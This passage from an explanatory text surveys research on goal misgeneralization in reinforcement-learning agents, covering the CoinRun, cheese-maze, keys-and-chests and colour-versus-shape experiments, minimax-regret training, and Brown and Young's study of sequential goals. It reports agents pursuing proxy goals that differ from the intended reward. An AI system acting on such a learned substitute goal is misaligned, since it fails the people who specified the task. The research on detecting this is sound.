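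A few counterexamples helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere in new levels. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

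*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to choose training levels. It distinguishes levels where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour from levels where they don't. Minimax-regret training aims to reduce the largest gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward, so it should favour levels that expose the wrong goal. This only works if the two goals lead to different behaviour in some of the available levels.

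Identifying those levels is harder than filling the empty cells for Spanish prose and English code. Even in CoinRun, the agents might have been running to the wall next to the coin at the end of the level, rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to rule this out. An agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so a list of starting positions doesn't cover all the situations it may encounter.

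A goal can also be useful during training without matching the reward perfectly. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Someone would have to suspect this habit already to think of testing levels with extra keys.

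Results from one environment may not hold in another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in other mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

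Brown and Young tested these agents on every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen. They gave each object a score for each agent, similar to the feature strengths in the Qwen3 experiment. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never involved such choices.

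Most of the agents had learned first to find one object and later to find another, and they often still valued features of the first object after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A test based only on the latest training task could therefore miss a goal from an earlier one. Brown and Young could test all 276 pairs of the 24 objects, but there are 2,024 groups of three, even without varying the objects' positions or the maze.
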